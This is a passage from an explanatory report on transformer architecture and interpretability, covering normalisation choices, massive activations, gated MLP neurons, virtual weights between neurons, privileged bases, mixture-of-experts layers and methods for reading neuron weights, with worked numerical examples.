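This keeps the stream itself at a fixed size, but gradients must pass through every normalisation on the way back, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes how this makes large models hard to train. Most language models now use pre-norm, which normalises only what the block reads:

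x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained small models with post-norm and with pre-norm and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. At 130 million weights, post-norm reached 26.95 and pre-norm 26.73. At one billion, pre-norm reached 17.02, while the post-norm run failed and ended at 1,391. Pre-norm gains this stability by leaving the stream free to grow, which affects late layers.

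### Doing without normalisation

Computing a root mean square for every token before every block takes time and memory, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs and outputs of LayerNorm in three trained transformers for images and speech. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay on its nearly straight middle part, and LayerNorm squashed the extreme values. They replaced normalisation with a function of that shape, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

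DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

α is one learned number per DyT layer, while γ and β are learned for each entry. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, [1, 2, 3] becomes [0.46, 0.76, 0.91] and [10, 20, 30] becomes almost [1, 1, 1]. DyT therefore bounds the signal, as normalisation does. Unlike normalisation, it computes each output entry from the matching input entry alone, and the length of a short vector still affects the next block's input.

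Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. The final loss with DyT was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm for the two smaller models and the same for the two larger ones, and average scores on 15 tasks were identical. The language models needed some adjustments, including different starting values for α and an extra learned scale after the token vectors. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a better function, which led to erf(αx + s), where s is a learned shift and erf is a rescaled version of the bell-curve probability in GELU. The paper reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences, but its abstract does not report such a gain for language models. Normalisation therefore seems replaceable, but its replacement still has to limit extreme values.

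### Neurons that never fire

A signal can also stop at individual neurons. The neuron at the start of this report had weights of [0.2, 0.3, 0.9], so if its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its weighted sum can't exceed 1.4. Suppose it uses ReLU and an overly large training step pushes its bias to −1.5. Its pre-activation is now negative for every possible input, so its activation and the gradients on its weights and bias are always zero. In the first hidden layer, where the inputs don't change during training, such a "dead" neuron can't recover. In a later layer, it may recover if the neurons before it change enough.

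Sigmoid neurons can get stuck in a similar way when their output is close to 0, because the curve is almost flat there. Glorot and Bengio saw this happen in the whole last hidden layer of their sigmoid networks. The neurons began to recover after about 100 passes through the data in a network with four hidden layers, but never did in a network with five.

Leaky ReLU avoids zero gradients by using a slope of 0.01 for negative pre-activations. Kaiming He and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this had a negligible effect on accuracy, which suggests that dead neurons weren't hurting those networks much. Letting the network learn the slope helped more and reduced the error of a 14-layer network from 33.8% to 32.6%. GELU and SiLU have a small but nonzero slope for most negative pre-activations, so a neuron is less likely to become permanently inactive.

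### A few enormous values

A few activations in trained transformers can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These "massive activations" are entries of the residual stream, not the outputs of single hidden neurons. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two of the stream's dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the text, so they act much like a bias term.

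Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced where massive activations come from. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the MLP block of the second layer produces values of around 400. In one example, the first token's normalised input to this block had an entry of 8.8 in dimension 894, while every other entry was below 2 in size. To test whether this entry was the cause, they took random vectors, moved the largest value in each to dimension 894, and fed them to the block. This produced the enormous outputs, but moving the largest value to dimension 0 or 1,742 did not.

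This happens because the weights make one of the block's 8,192 hidden neurons, number 1,417, respond very strongly to dimension 894. The neuron is gated, and the two values it multiplies both grow with the entry in that dimension. Once the entry is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the neuron's activation, which the neuron's output weights carry into a few dimensions of the stream. Mao and colleagues found such a controlling dimension in all six models they examined.

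Suppose one of the 2,048 entries in such a token's vector is 400 and the others have size 1. The root mean square is about 8.9, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.11 and leaves the large one at 45. The next block then receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) links these near-constant vectors to "attention sinks", tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Very large values can also overflow. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that in Google's Gemma-3 they exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, and turned into infinities.

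### Do late layers still contribute?

In a pre-norm model, the stream grows as each block adds to it. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to what is already there. The second block turns the stream by 45°. By the 65th block, the stream has length 8, so the same addition turns it by only 7°. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that after L such additions, a block needs an output of length about √L to have a comparable influence. Training can enlarge the later outputs, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

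Sun, Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from trained models, without retraining, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, removing a layer after about the 18th often made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, the late layers mattered most. Two models of 130 million weights that differed only in where they normalised showed the same contrast, which is good evidence that pre-norm plays a part. The theoretical support is weaker. They state in the abstract that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, but they prove only that the growth is somewhere between linear and exponential. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed weights and activations, which trained models don't have.

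A layer can affect a model's predictions even if skipping it barely lowers the MMLU score. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers added or the predictions for later tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers seem to adjust the current prediction without building much on one another. A multiple-choice score like MMLU's changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes, so many of these adjustments wouldn't affect it.

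The share of a network's layers that counts as used depends heavily on how it is measured. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the layer where a model switches from computing new content to refining its answer. For Qwen2.5-32B on a test of everyday language, the switch came 69% of the way through the network when they compared the direction of each layer's output with the residual stream, and 97% when they checked where the likeliest next tokens began to match the final ones. In one small model, the switch came 75% of the way through on one task and 7% on another by the same measure. Within a measure, the share mostly stayed similar for larger models, for models trained to reason at length and for harder problems, but the results vary too much to show how many layers are wasted.

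Sun, Song and colleagues multiplied the output of the normalisation in layer l by 1/√l so that late layers would contribute more. This slows the growth in the variance of the residual stream. In a model of 130 million weights, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 without the change and about 25 with it. The change also lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion weights, a reduction of 0.08 in the loss, and lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50 at seven billion weights.

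Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, did not find the same benefit. Scaling changed the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in their model with 360 million weights and from 1.96 to 1.97 in the one with 1.7 billion, and the scaled models relied on their late layers even less than the ordinary ones did. Length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kapl and colleagues trained the larger model on 400 billion tokens, while Sun, Song and colleagues trained their one-billion-weight model on 8.9 billion and their largest on 20 billion.

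Kapl and colleagues had more success growing a network during training, starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. At 1.7 billion weights, their best version had the same loss as an ordinary model but solved 18.6% of a set of maths word problems, while the ordinary model solved 13.8%. On a test of tracking variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also use pre-norm, so pre-norm alone can't explain idle late layers, and training must also matter.

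## How do the dense layers of a transformer pass activations on?

The hidden neurons of a transformer connect to each other indirectly, through the residual stream. Each MLP block combines its activations into a single vector and adds it to the stream, which every later block reads. A neuron can therefore affect neurons many layers later, and the weights determine how strongly it connects to each of them. In a plain stack of dense layers, by contrast, each activation goes directly to every neuron in the next layer.

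### One block, step by step

In a pre-norm transformer, the attention part of a layer first adds its output to the stream. The MLP block then does the following at each token position:

1. It normalises a copy of the stream's vector x.
2. It multiplies the copy by a matrix W_in, which has one row of input weights per hidden neuron. The results are the pre-activations.
3. It applies the activation function f to each pre-activation separately, which gives the activations.
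4. It multiplies the activations by a matrix W_out, which has one column of output weights per hidden neuron. The result is as long as x.
5. It adds this result to the stream.

In one line:

x_new = x + W_out f(W_in Norm(x))

The formula has no biases because many current models leave them out. This makes little difference in principle. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an input that always equals 1 can replace a bias, since the weight on that input then adds a constant.

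Suppose a stream holds three numbers, x = (2, −2, 2), and a block has two ReLU neurons. The root mean square of x is 2, so dividing x by it gives the normalised copy (1, −1, 1).

| Neuron | Input weights | Pre-activation | Activation | Output weights | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) |
| B | (0, 2, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

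The stream becomes (4, −2, 0). A real block has several times as many neurons as the stream has entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The last column of the table suggests another way to write the block. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and uᵢ is its vector of output weights, then

MLP output = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward block adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the block's output. Neurons in the same block don't affect one another, because they all receive the same input, so setting one activation to zero removes only that neuron's vector from the output. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) follows earlier work by Geva and colleagues in comparing the block to a memory, in which the input weights are keys and the output weights are the stored contents.

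### From ReLU to gated neurons

The feed-forward block in *Attention Is All You Need* used ReLU and had biases in both dense layers. Later designs often dropped the biases and used smoother activation functions such as GELU. A larger change was to have each neuron compute two weighted sums of its input and multiply them.

Dauphin and colleagues had introduced gated linear units in 2016 for convolutional language models. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put them into the MLP block. In current notation, the gated block computes

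MLP(x) = W_out ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x) )

where x is now the normalised vector and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron has two sets of reading weights, one row of W_gate and one row of W_in, and its activation is

a = f(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

This is called SwiGLU when f is SiLU and GeGLU when f is GELU. The second half of the block hasn't changed, so its output is still a sum of activations, each multiplied by its output weights.

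The gated version has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden neurons by a third to keep the number of weights the same. With a stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 ordinary neurons and 2,048 gated ones both take 4,718,592 weights per block. He trained eight versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder transformer, to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better.

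| Hidden neurons | Loss |
|---|---|
| SiLU | 1.683 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Gated with sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Gated with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gated with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gated with SiLU (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gated with GELU (GeGLU) | 1.633 |

Every gated version did better than every ordinary one. Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered perplexity by about 4%. Each figure comes from a single full run, but shorter runs, repeated four times, varied by only 0.003 to 0.010, so the differences are probably not due to chance. After further training, the advantage on language tasks was less consistent. SwiGLU raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.8 to 74.6, but its gain on the SQuAD reading test was within the usual variation between runs.

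In the version with no activation function, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. The product is nonlinear, so the block doesn't collapse into a single linear layer. This version still beat the ordinary ReLU block by 0.029.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated variants such as SwiGLU and GeGLU, attributing it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Even so, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

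### Negative activations

An ordinary SiLU neuron never outputs less than about −0.28, but a gated neuron's output has no lower limit because its second factor can be any number. The table shows the activation of a SwiGLU neuron for five pairs of readings.

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | SiLU(w_gate · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
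| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

A gated neuron's activation of −5.28 changes the residual stream as much as an activation of 5.28 would, but it subtracts 5.28 times the neuron's output weights instead of adding them. Anyone who looks only at the neuron's largest positive activations therefore misses its effect in the opposite direction.

The sign of the activation has no meaning without the output weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation and the output weights both change sign and their product stays the same. Reversing w_gate does change the behaviour, because SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. They also warn against treating SiLU as a smooth ReLU. When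 the gate reading is slightly negative, as in the third and fourth rows, the neuron does the opposite of what it does when the gate is open, and they found trained neurons in which this matters.

### How many neurons a model has

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with public weights, has a stream of 4,096 numbers, 32 layers and 14,336 hidden neurons per layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives these figures. The configuration values in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) match them and also show that the MLP blocks have no biases. The model has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 hidden neurons, each a SwiGLU neuron with three vectors of 4,096 weights.

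| Part of the model | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5.64 billion |
| Attention | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1.34 billion |
| Input and output token vectors | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |

The MLP blocks hold 70% of the model's 8.03 billion weights. This share tends to be higher in larger models. The version with 405 billion weights has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons and a stream of 16,384 numbers, and its MLP blocks hold about 330 billion weights, or 81%.

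Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B expands the stream to 3.5 times its width. Shazeer's rule for keeping the number of weights constant would reduce the old fourfold expansion to about 2.7 times, or 10,923 neurons, so Meta made the MLP blocks wider than the rule would have.

For each token, the model computes 458,752 hidden activations, all of which pass through a stream of 4,096 numbers. There are 112 neurons for every entry in the stream, so the neurons can't each have their own entry.

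### The stream as a running sum

The residual stream only adds the blocks' outputs to the token's initial vector. Each MLP output is a sum over neurons, so the stream contains a separate term aᵢuᵢ for every earlier neuron, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and uᵢ is its output weight vector.

A term stays in the residual stream's sum through all later layers unless another component adds the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancelling in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron detects a direction in the stream and then subtracts it, which may free up room for other information.

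A later neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with this sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. So its pre-activation splits exactly into one term per earlier component. For a later neuron j with input weights wⱼ,

zⱼ = (wⱼ · x) / r = Σᵢ aᵢ (wⱼ · uᵢ) / r + terms from attention and the token's initial vector

Here r is the root mean square that normalisation divides by, and wⱼ already includes the normalisation's learned scales. Knittel and Pfister derive the same formula for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean from each vector.

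The dot product wⱼ · uᵢ therefore acts as the weight wⱼᵢ would in a plain dense layer, although the model does not store it. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights". They exist between any two layers, however far apart.

Neuron A from the earlier example has output weights (1, 0, −1) and an activation of 2. Suppose that neuron C, in the next layer, has input weights (1, 2, −1). The direct connection from A to C is

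1 × 1 + 0 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

and A contributes 2 × 2 = 4 before normalisation. Suppose also that the next layer's attention adds (−2, 4, −2) before C reads the stream. The stream is then (2, 2, −2), whose root mean square is 2, so normalisation halves every contribution.

| Source | Vector in the stream | Dot product with (1, 2, −1) | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before A's block | (2, −2, 2) | −4 | −2 |
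| Neuron A | (2, 0, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Next layer's attention | (−2, 4, −2) | 8 | 4 |
| Total | (2, 2, −2) | 8 | 4 |

If C is gated, it has two direct connections from A, one through its gate weights and one through its linear input weights. The effect of either connection on C's activation depends on the value C computes from the other set of weights, because C multiplies the gate and linear values together.

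A neuron can also affect C through the divisor r, which changes whenever the stream's length changes. Suppose the stream is (0, 3, 0). Its root mean square is 1.73, and C's pre-activation is 6/1.73 = 3.46. Now suppose another neuron adds (3, 0, 3), which is at right angles to C's input weights, so the neuron's direct connection to C is zero. The stream becomes (3, 3, 3), its root mean square rises to 3, and C's pre-activation falls to 2. In a real model, one neuron among hundreds of thousands usually changes the stream's length very little, but the massive activations described earlier are an exception.

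### Direct and indirect routes

A neuron can influence a later one in three ways, one of which is a direct connection between neurons at the same token position.

In the direct connection worked out above, the earlier neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream, and the later neuron reads them from it.

**Through attention.** An attention head at a later token reads the stream at the earlier token, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Suppose a head copies the first entry of the stream at the earlier token into the second entry at the later one, with an attention weight of 0.25 on the earlier token. Ignoring normalisation, neuron A's vector (2, 0, −2) arrives as (0, 0.5, 0), which contributes 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 to a later neuron with C's input weights. This route is also linear if the attention weights are held fixed. But A's vector can also change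 those weights, and that effect isn't linear.

Neuron A can also affect C through neurons in the layers between them. Suppose C is at least two layers after A, and a ReLU neuron D in a layer between them has input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights (0, −1, 0). A raises D's pre-activation by 2. If D is on, it adds a further (0, −2, 0) to the stream, which contributes −4 to C, again ignoring normalisation. This cancels A's direct contribution of 4, so A has no net effect on C despite their strong direct connection.

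The number of routes grows very quickly with depth. Even counting only direct connections, Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion, since it has 496 pairs of layers and about 206 million neuron pairs between any two layers. The 5.6 billion MLP weights determine all of these connections, so training can't set them independently. Changing one neuron's output weights changes its connections to all later neurons.

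Many of the connections must therefore be accidental. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in a stream of d numbers averages exactly 1/d. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses this value as the chance level for scoring every pair of components in a model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives a typical cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016. This is small, but a neuron in the last layer receives the combined output of 444,416 earlier neurons.

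Even a large connection may be accidental. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a transformer with one layer and a stream of 256 numbers. The model's strongest direct connection from the input token "IN" to any output token raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection could only make predictions worse, but other routes through the model usually outweighed it. The whole model breaks down into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, attention and learned features of the MLP block. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01.

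Knittel and Pfister looked for the connections that matter between neurons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They scored each earlier neuron by the square of its direct connection to the target neuron, multiplied by how much its activation varies across texts, and scored attention outputs the same way. They then kept only the highest-scoring sources for each target and replaced the rest with their average values. Small subsets were enough to preserve most neurons' activations. When they replaced sources in every layer at once, so that errors could build up, perplexity stayed close to normal as long as they didn't replace too many. Neurons also tended to depend most on nearby layers.

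This is good evidence that neurons interact much more sparsely than the 102 billion possible connections would allow. The removed sources still matter, though, because their average values remain in the sum and act as a bias.

### Why the neurons' axes are special

The entries of a vector depend on the axes used to describe it. Rotating the axes changes the entries but not the vector's length or its angle to other vectors. A single entry means something on its own only if the network treats that axis differently from other directions.

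The architecture mostly doesn't favor particular coordinates in the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrix multiplications, and a rotation can be built into those matrices. For example, rotating by 90° in the first two coordinates turns A's output weights (1, 0, −1) into (0, 1, −1) and C's input weights (1, 2, −1) into (−2, 1, −1). The first two entries of each vector change, but the dot product is still 2. Applying the same rotation to all the weights that read from or write to the stream gives a model that computes the same function with different numbers in its stream. This also works with RMSNorm once its learned scales have been merged into the next matrix, because a rotation doesn't change the root mean square.

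Rotating the hidden neurons' pre-activations in this way would change the block's function, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with pre-activations (1, −1) have activations (1, 0). Rotating the pre-activations by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers therefore call the hidden neurons a privileged basis. Only minor changes, such as reordering the neurons or rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights as described earlier, leave the block's function intact.

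In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of numbers that Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between singular and plural verbs, replacing everything outside the set with its average. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used hidden activations than when they used the entries of the MLP block's output. The output contains no information that the hidden activations lack, so the difference must come from how the two sets of axes divide it up. They suggest the privileged basis as the reason. But a privileged axis need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so this result alone doesn't show that individual neurons have clear meanings.

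In trained models, massive activations sit in just a few entries of the residual stream, which complicates the claim that the stream's axes are arbitrary. If they were, large values should be spread over many entries. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 entries sometimes reached absolute values above 6.

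They first confirmed that the trained model doesn't need these particular axes. Randomly rotating all its matrices barely changed the loss. Changing the normalisation so that it had no preferred axes didn't remove the extreme values. They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every block. These learned just as well, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream and appeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks used.

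They mainly suspected Adam, the usual method for updating weights during training. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's update based on that weight's own recent gradients, so its results depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simple experiment. If you rotate a network's weights, train it and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proven that Adam was the cause. Still, the stream's axes seem to be special because of the training method, while the hidden neurons' axes are special because of the network's structure.

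### Mixture-of-experts models

In the models described so far, every token goes through every neuron. A mixture-of-experts model instead has several MLP blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small extra matrix, the router, computes one score per expert from the token's vector. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

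output = Σ pₑ · MLPₑ(x), summed over the chosen experts e

where pₑ is a weight that the router's scores determine. If each layer of Llama 3.1 8B had eight MLP blocks of the present size and used two per token, it would hold 45 billion MLP weights but use only 11 billion of them for any one token. The model could store much more without a matching increase in computation.

The formula for direct connections still holds, with each neuron's activation multiplied by its expert's weight pₑ. Neurons in experts the router didn't select have no activation for that token and contribute nothing. Unlike ReLU, the router can make the output jump. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the stream can replace one with the other, and thousands of neurons switch on or off together.

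Mixtures of experts are older than the transformer, and *Attention Is All You Need* lists one among the translation systems in its comparison. Meta chose what it calls a "standard, dense" transformer for Llama 3, meaning that every token uses all the weights. Since then, mixtures of experts have become common among the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Their share of all models in use in 2026 is harder to estimate, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architecture of their leading models.

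### Dense heads

A language model normally ends with a matrix that turns the last stream vector into one score per token in its vocabulary. Developers who want a label or a rating instead can replace this matrix with a small dense network, known as a head. They can train only the head, leaving the transformer's weights unchanged, or train both together.

The simplest head is a single linear layer. A head that sorts texts into three classes with Llama 3.1 8B needs 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights and three biases. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons raises this to about 4.1 million weights, less than a thousandth of the model. Reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, typically have a head with a single output, so in a model of this width, one vector of 4,096 weights turns the final stream vector into a score.

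The head takes one vector for the whole text, but the transformer produces one per token. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, developers usually use the last token's vector, since only that position has access to the full text. Other designs combine the vectors from all positions. *Distance-based Self-Attention Network for Natural Language Inference* (2017) uses a two-layer dense network to compute each token's weight in each entry of the combined vector.

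A linear head on the last token's vector computes a weighted sum of the stream, as a neuron does. The dot product of the head's weights with a hidden neuron's output weights gives that neuron's direct connection to the score. A head with its own hidden neurons adds one more nonlinear step, and their activations go straight to the next dense layer, unlike the hidden activations inside the transformer.

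## What can the weights show without running the network?

Analyzing a model's weights doesn't depend on a choice of inputs, whereas activations collected from a large dataset reflect that dataset's biases. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason in *From Weights to Concepts* for studying CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only the weights of its attention heads. The argument applies equally to dense layers. A neuron that responds only to Finnish legal terms might never activate strongly on a million tokens of English news, but its weights are as easy to inspect as any other neuron's.

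To interpret a list of 4,096 weights from one neuron, researchers have to compare it with something else in the model, such as the same neuron's other weights or the vectors that represent tokens.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A transformer neuron's input and output weights are both directions in the residual stream, so the cosine between them shows whether the neuron adds more of what it detects, removes it or writes something else. In the earlier example of an MLP block, neuron B had input weights (0, 2, 1) and output weights (0, 3, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, so when B is active, it adds more of what it detects. Neuron A had input weights (1, 0, 1) and output weights (1, 0, −1). Their cosine is zero, so A writes in a direction perpendicular to the one it detects.

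A gated neuron has three weight vectors, w_gate, w_in and w_out, and each pair has a cosine. Gerstner and Schütze used two of these cosines to sort neurons into classes. Reversing both w_in and w_out doesn't change what a neuron does. It also leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so the sign of that cosine is meaningful, but it flips the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, so only the size of that one matters. With 0.5 as the threshold, the first cosine can be clearly positive, clearly negative or neither, and the second can be clearly different from zero or not, which gives six classes.

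| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate lies along w_out | w_gate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| In between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Suppose that one direction in the stream means "the next word is *review*" and another means "a verb comes next". An enrichment neuron with all three vectors along the *review* direction adds more *review* when it is already present. A conditional enrichment neuron reads and writes *review*, but its gate reads the verb direction. While the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the stream's *review* component, whether positive or negative. The two kinds of depletion neuron subtract where these add. A proportional change neuron has its gate and output vectors along *review* and its w_in along the verb direction, so when *review* is present, it adds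 or subtracts *review* depending on whether the stream indicates a verb. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that it doesn't read.

The third cosine, between w_gate and w_in, can be inferred from the other two only when those two are close to 0, 1 or −1. For example, if w_gate and w_in are at right angles and w_out lies halfway between them, both cosines with w_out are 0.71. The neuron then counts as an enrichment neuron even though it reads two different directions. Gerstner and Schütze label such cases "atypical".

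The threshold of 0.5 is far above 0.016, the typical cosine between random directions in Llama 3.1 8B. But at a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60°, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as "orthogonal", although 0.4 is also far above the typical cosine for random directions. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many of their orthogonal output neurons had cosines clearly to one side of it.

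The 12 models examined came from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 9 billion weights. In all 12, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. So neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect, while neurons in the last layers tend to weaken it. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 half of them did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers had fewer neurons that wrote along a direction they read, and these often belonged to the proportional change or depletion classes.

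The cosines rarely came close to 1, so even enrichment neurons usually add something new along with what they detect. For example, a neuron might detect *Ireland* and write *Dublin*. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help the model recall facts by adding related concepts, and that depletion neurons later remove information that isn't needed for the prediction. They hadn't yet tested this by disabling the neurons. The pattern also seems to depend on the type of neuron, since earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which has ungated GELU neurons.

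In most neurons, w_gate and w_in were nearly at right angles, but they often respond to related things, so a small cosine between two weight vectors doesn't show that they have different meanings. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a concept in that direction increases the dot product with each. If both sets of weights were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly anywhere on one side of a line. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has a strong positive activation only in one quadrant, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking".

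The cosines between a neuron's weights can be computed exactly, but they don't determine which vectors reach the neuron in practice. For example, one depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has output weights that point away from the token *again*, and its two sets of reading weights have a cosine of −0.72. When the gate reading is strongly positive, the other reading should therefore usually be negative, which would make the activation negative. But on 20 million tokens of training text, the neuron often had positive activations. Where *again* was a plausible next word, as after *once*, the gate reading was slightly negative, and the neuron strengthened *again* instead of weakening it.

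### Which tokens a neuron's weights point to

A language model's output matrix holds one vector per token. Vocabulary projection takes the dot product of a neuron's output weights with each of these vectors, to show which tokens' scores the neuron directly raises or lowers. Suppose the tokens *red*, *blue* and *green* have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and neuron A's output weights are (1, 0, −1). The dot products are then 1, 0 and −1. With an activation of 2, A raises the score of *red* by 2 and lowers the score of *green* by 2, ignoring the final normalisation. Researchers also apply vocabulary projection to input weights, to see which tokens' directions a neuron responds to.

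For input weights, the method makes sense only if the stream at that layer represents tokens in roughly the directions of U. Early in the network, the stream is still close to the input token vectors. Llama 3.1 8B stores these in a separate matrix from U, so comparing its early layers with the output vocabulary can mislead. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the comparison is also valid in its early layers.

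A second problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, perhaps because models store more features than they have neurons. The projection of such a neuron mixes the tokens of all these features. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced a method, ROTATE, to separate them.

ROTATE looks for directions near the neuron's weight vector whose projection singles out a few tokens. It measures this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from all the rest:

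Kurt(z) = average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here the zᵢ are the token scores, μ is their average and σ is their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If ten tokens out of 1,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is 95. If half the tokens have a score of 1 and half have 0, it is −2.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis is related to meaning by comparing neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis also reflects something the model learned, because in a newer OLMo model it was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, most of all in the middle and last layers.

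For a weight vector w, the method then works as follows:

1. It draws a random vector h and reflects w in the plane at right angles to h. The result, v, has the same length as w but a different direction.
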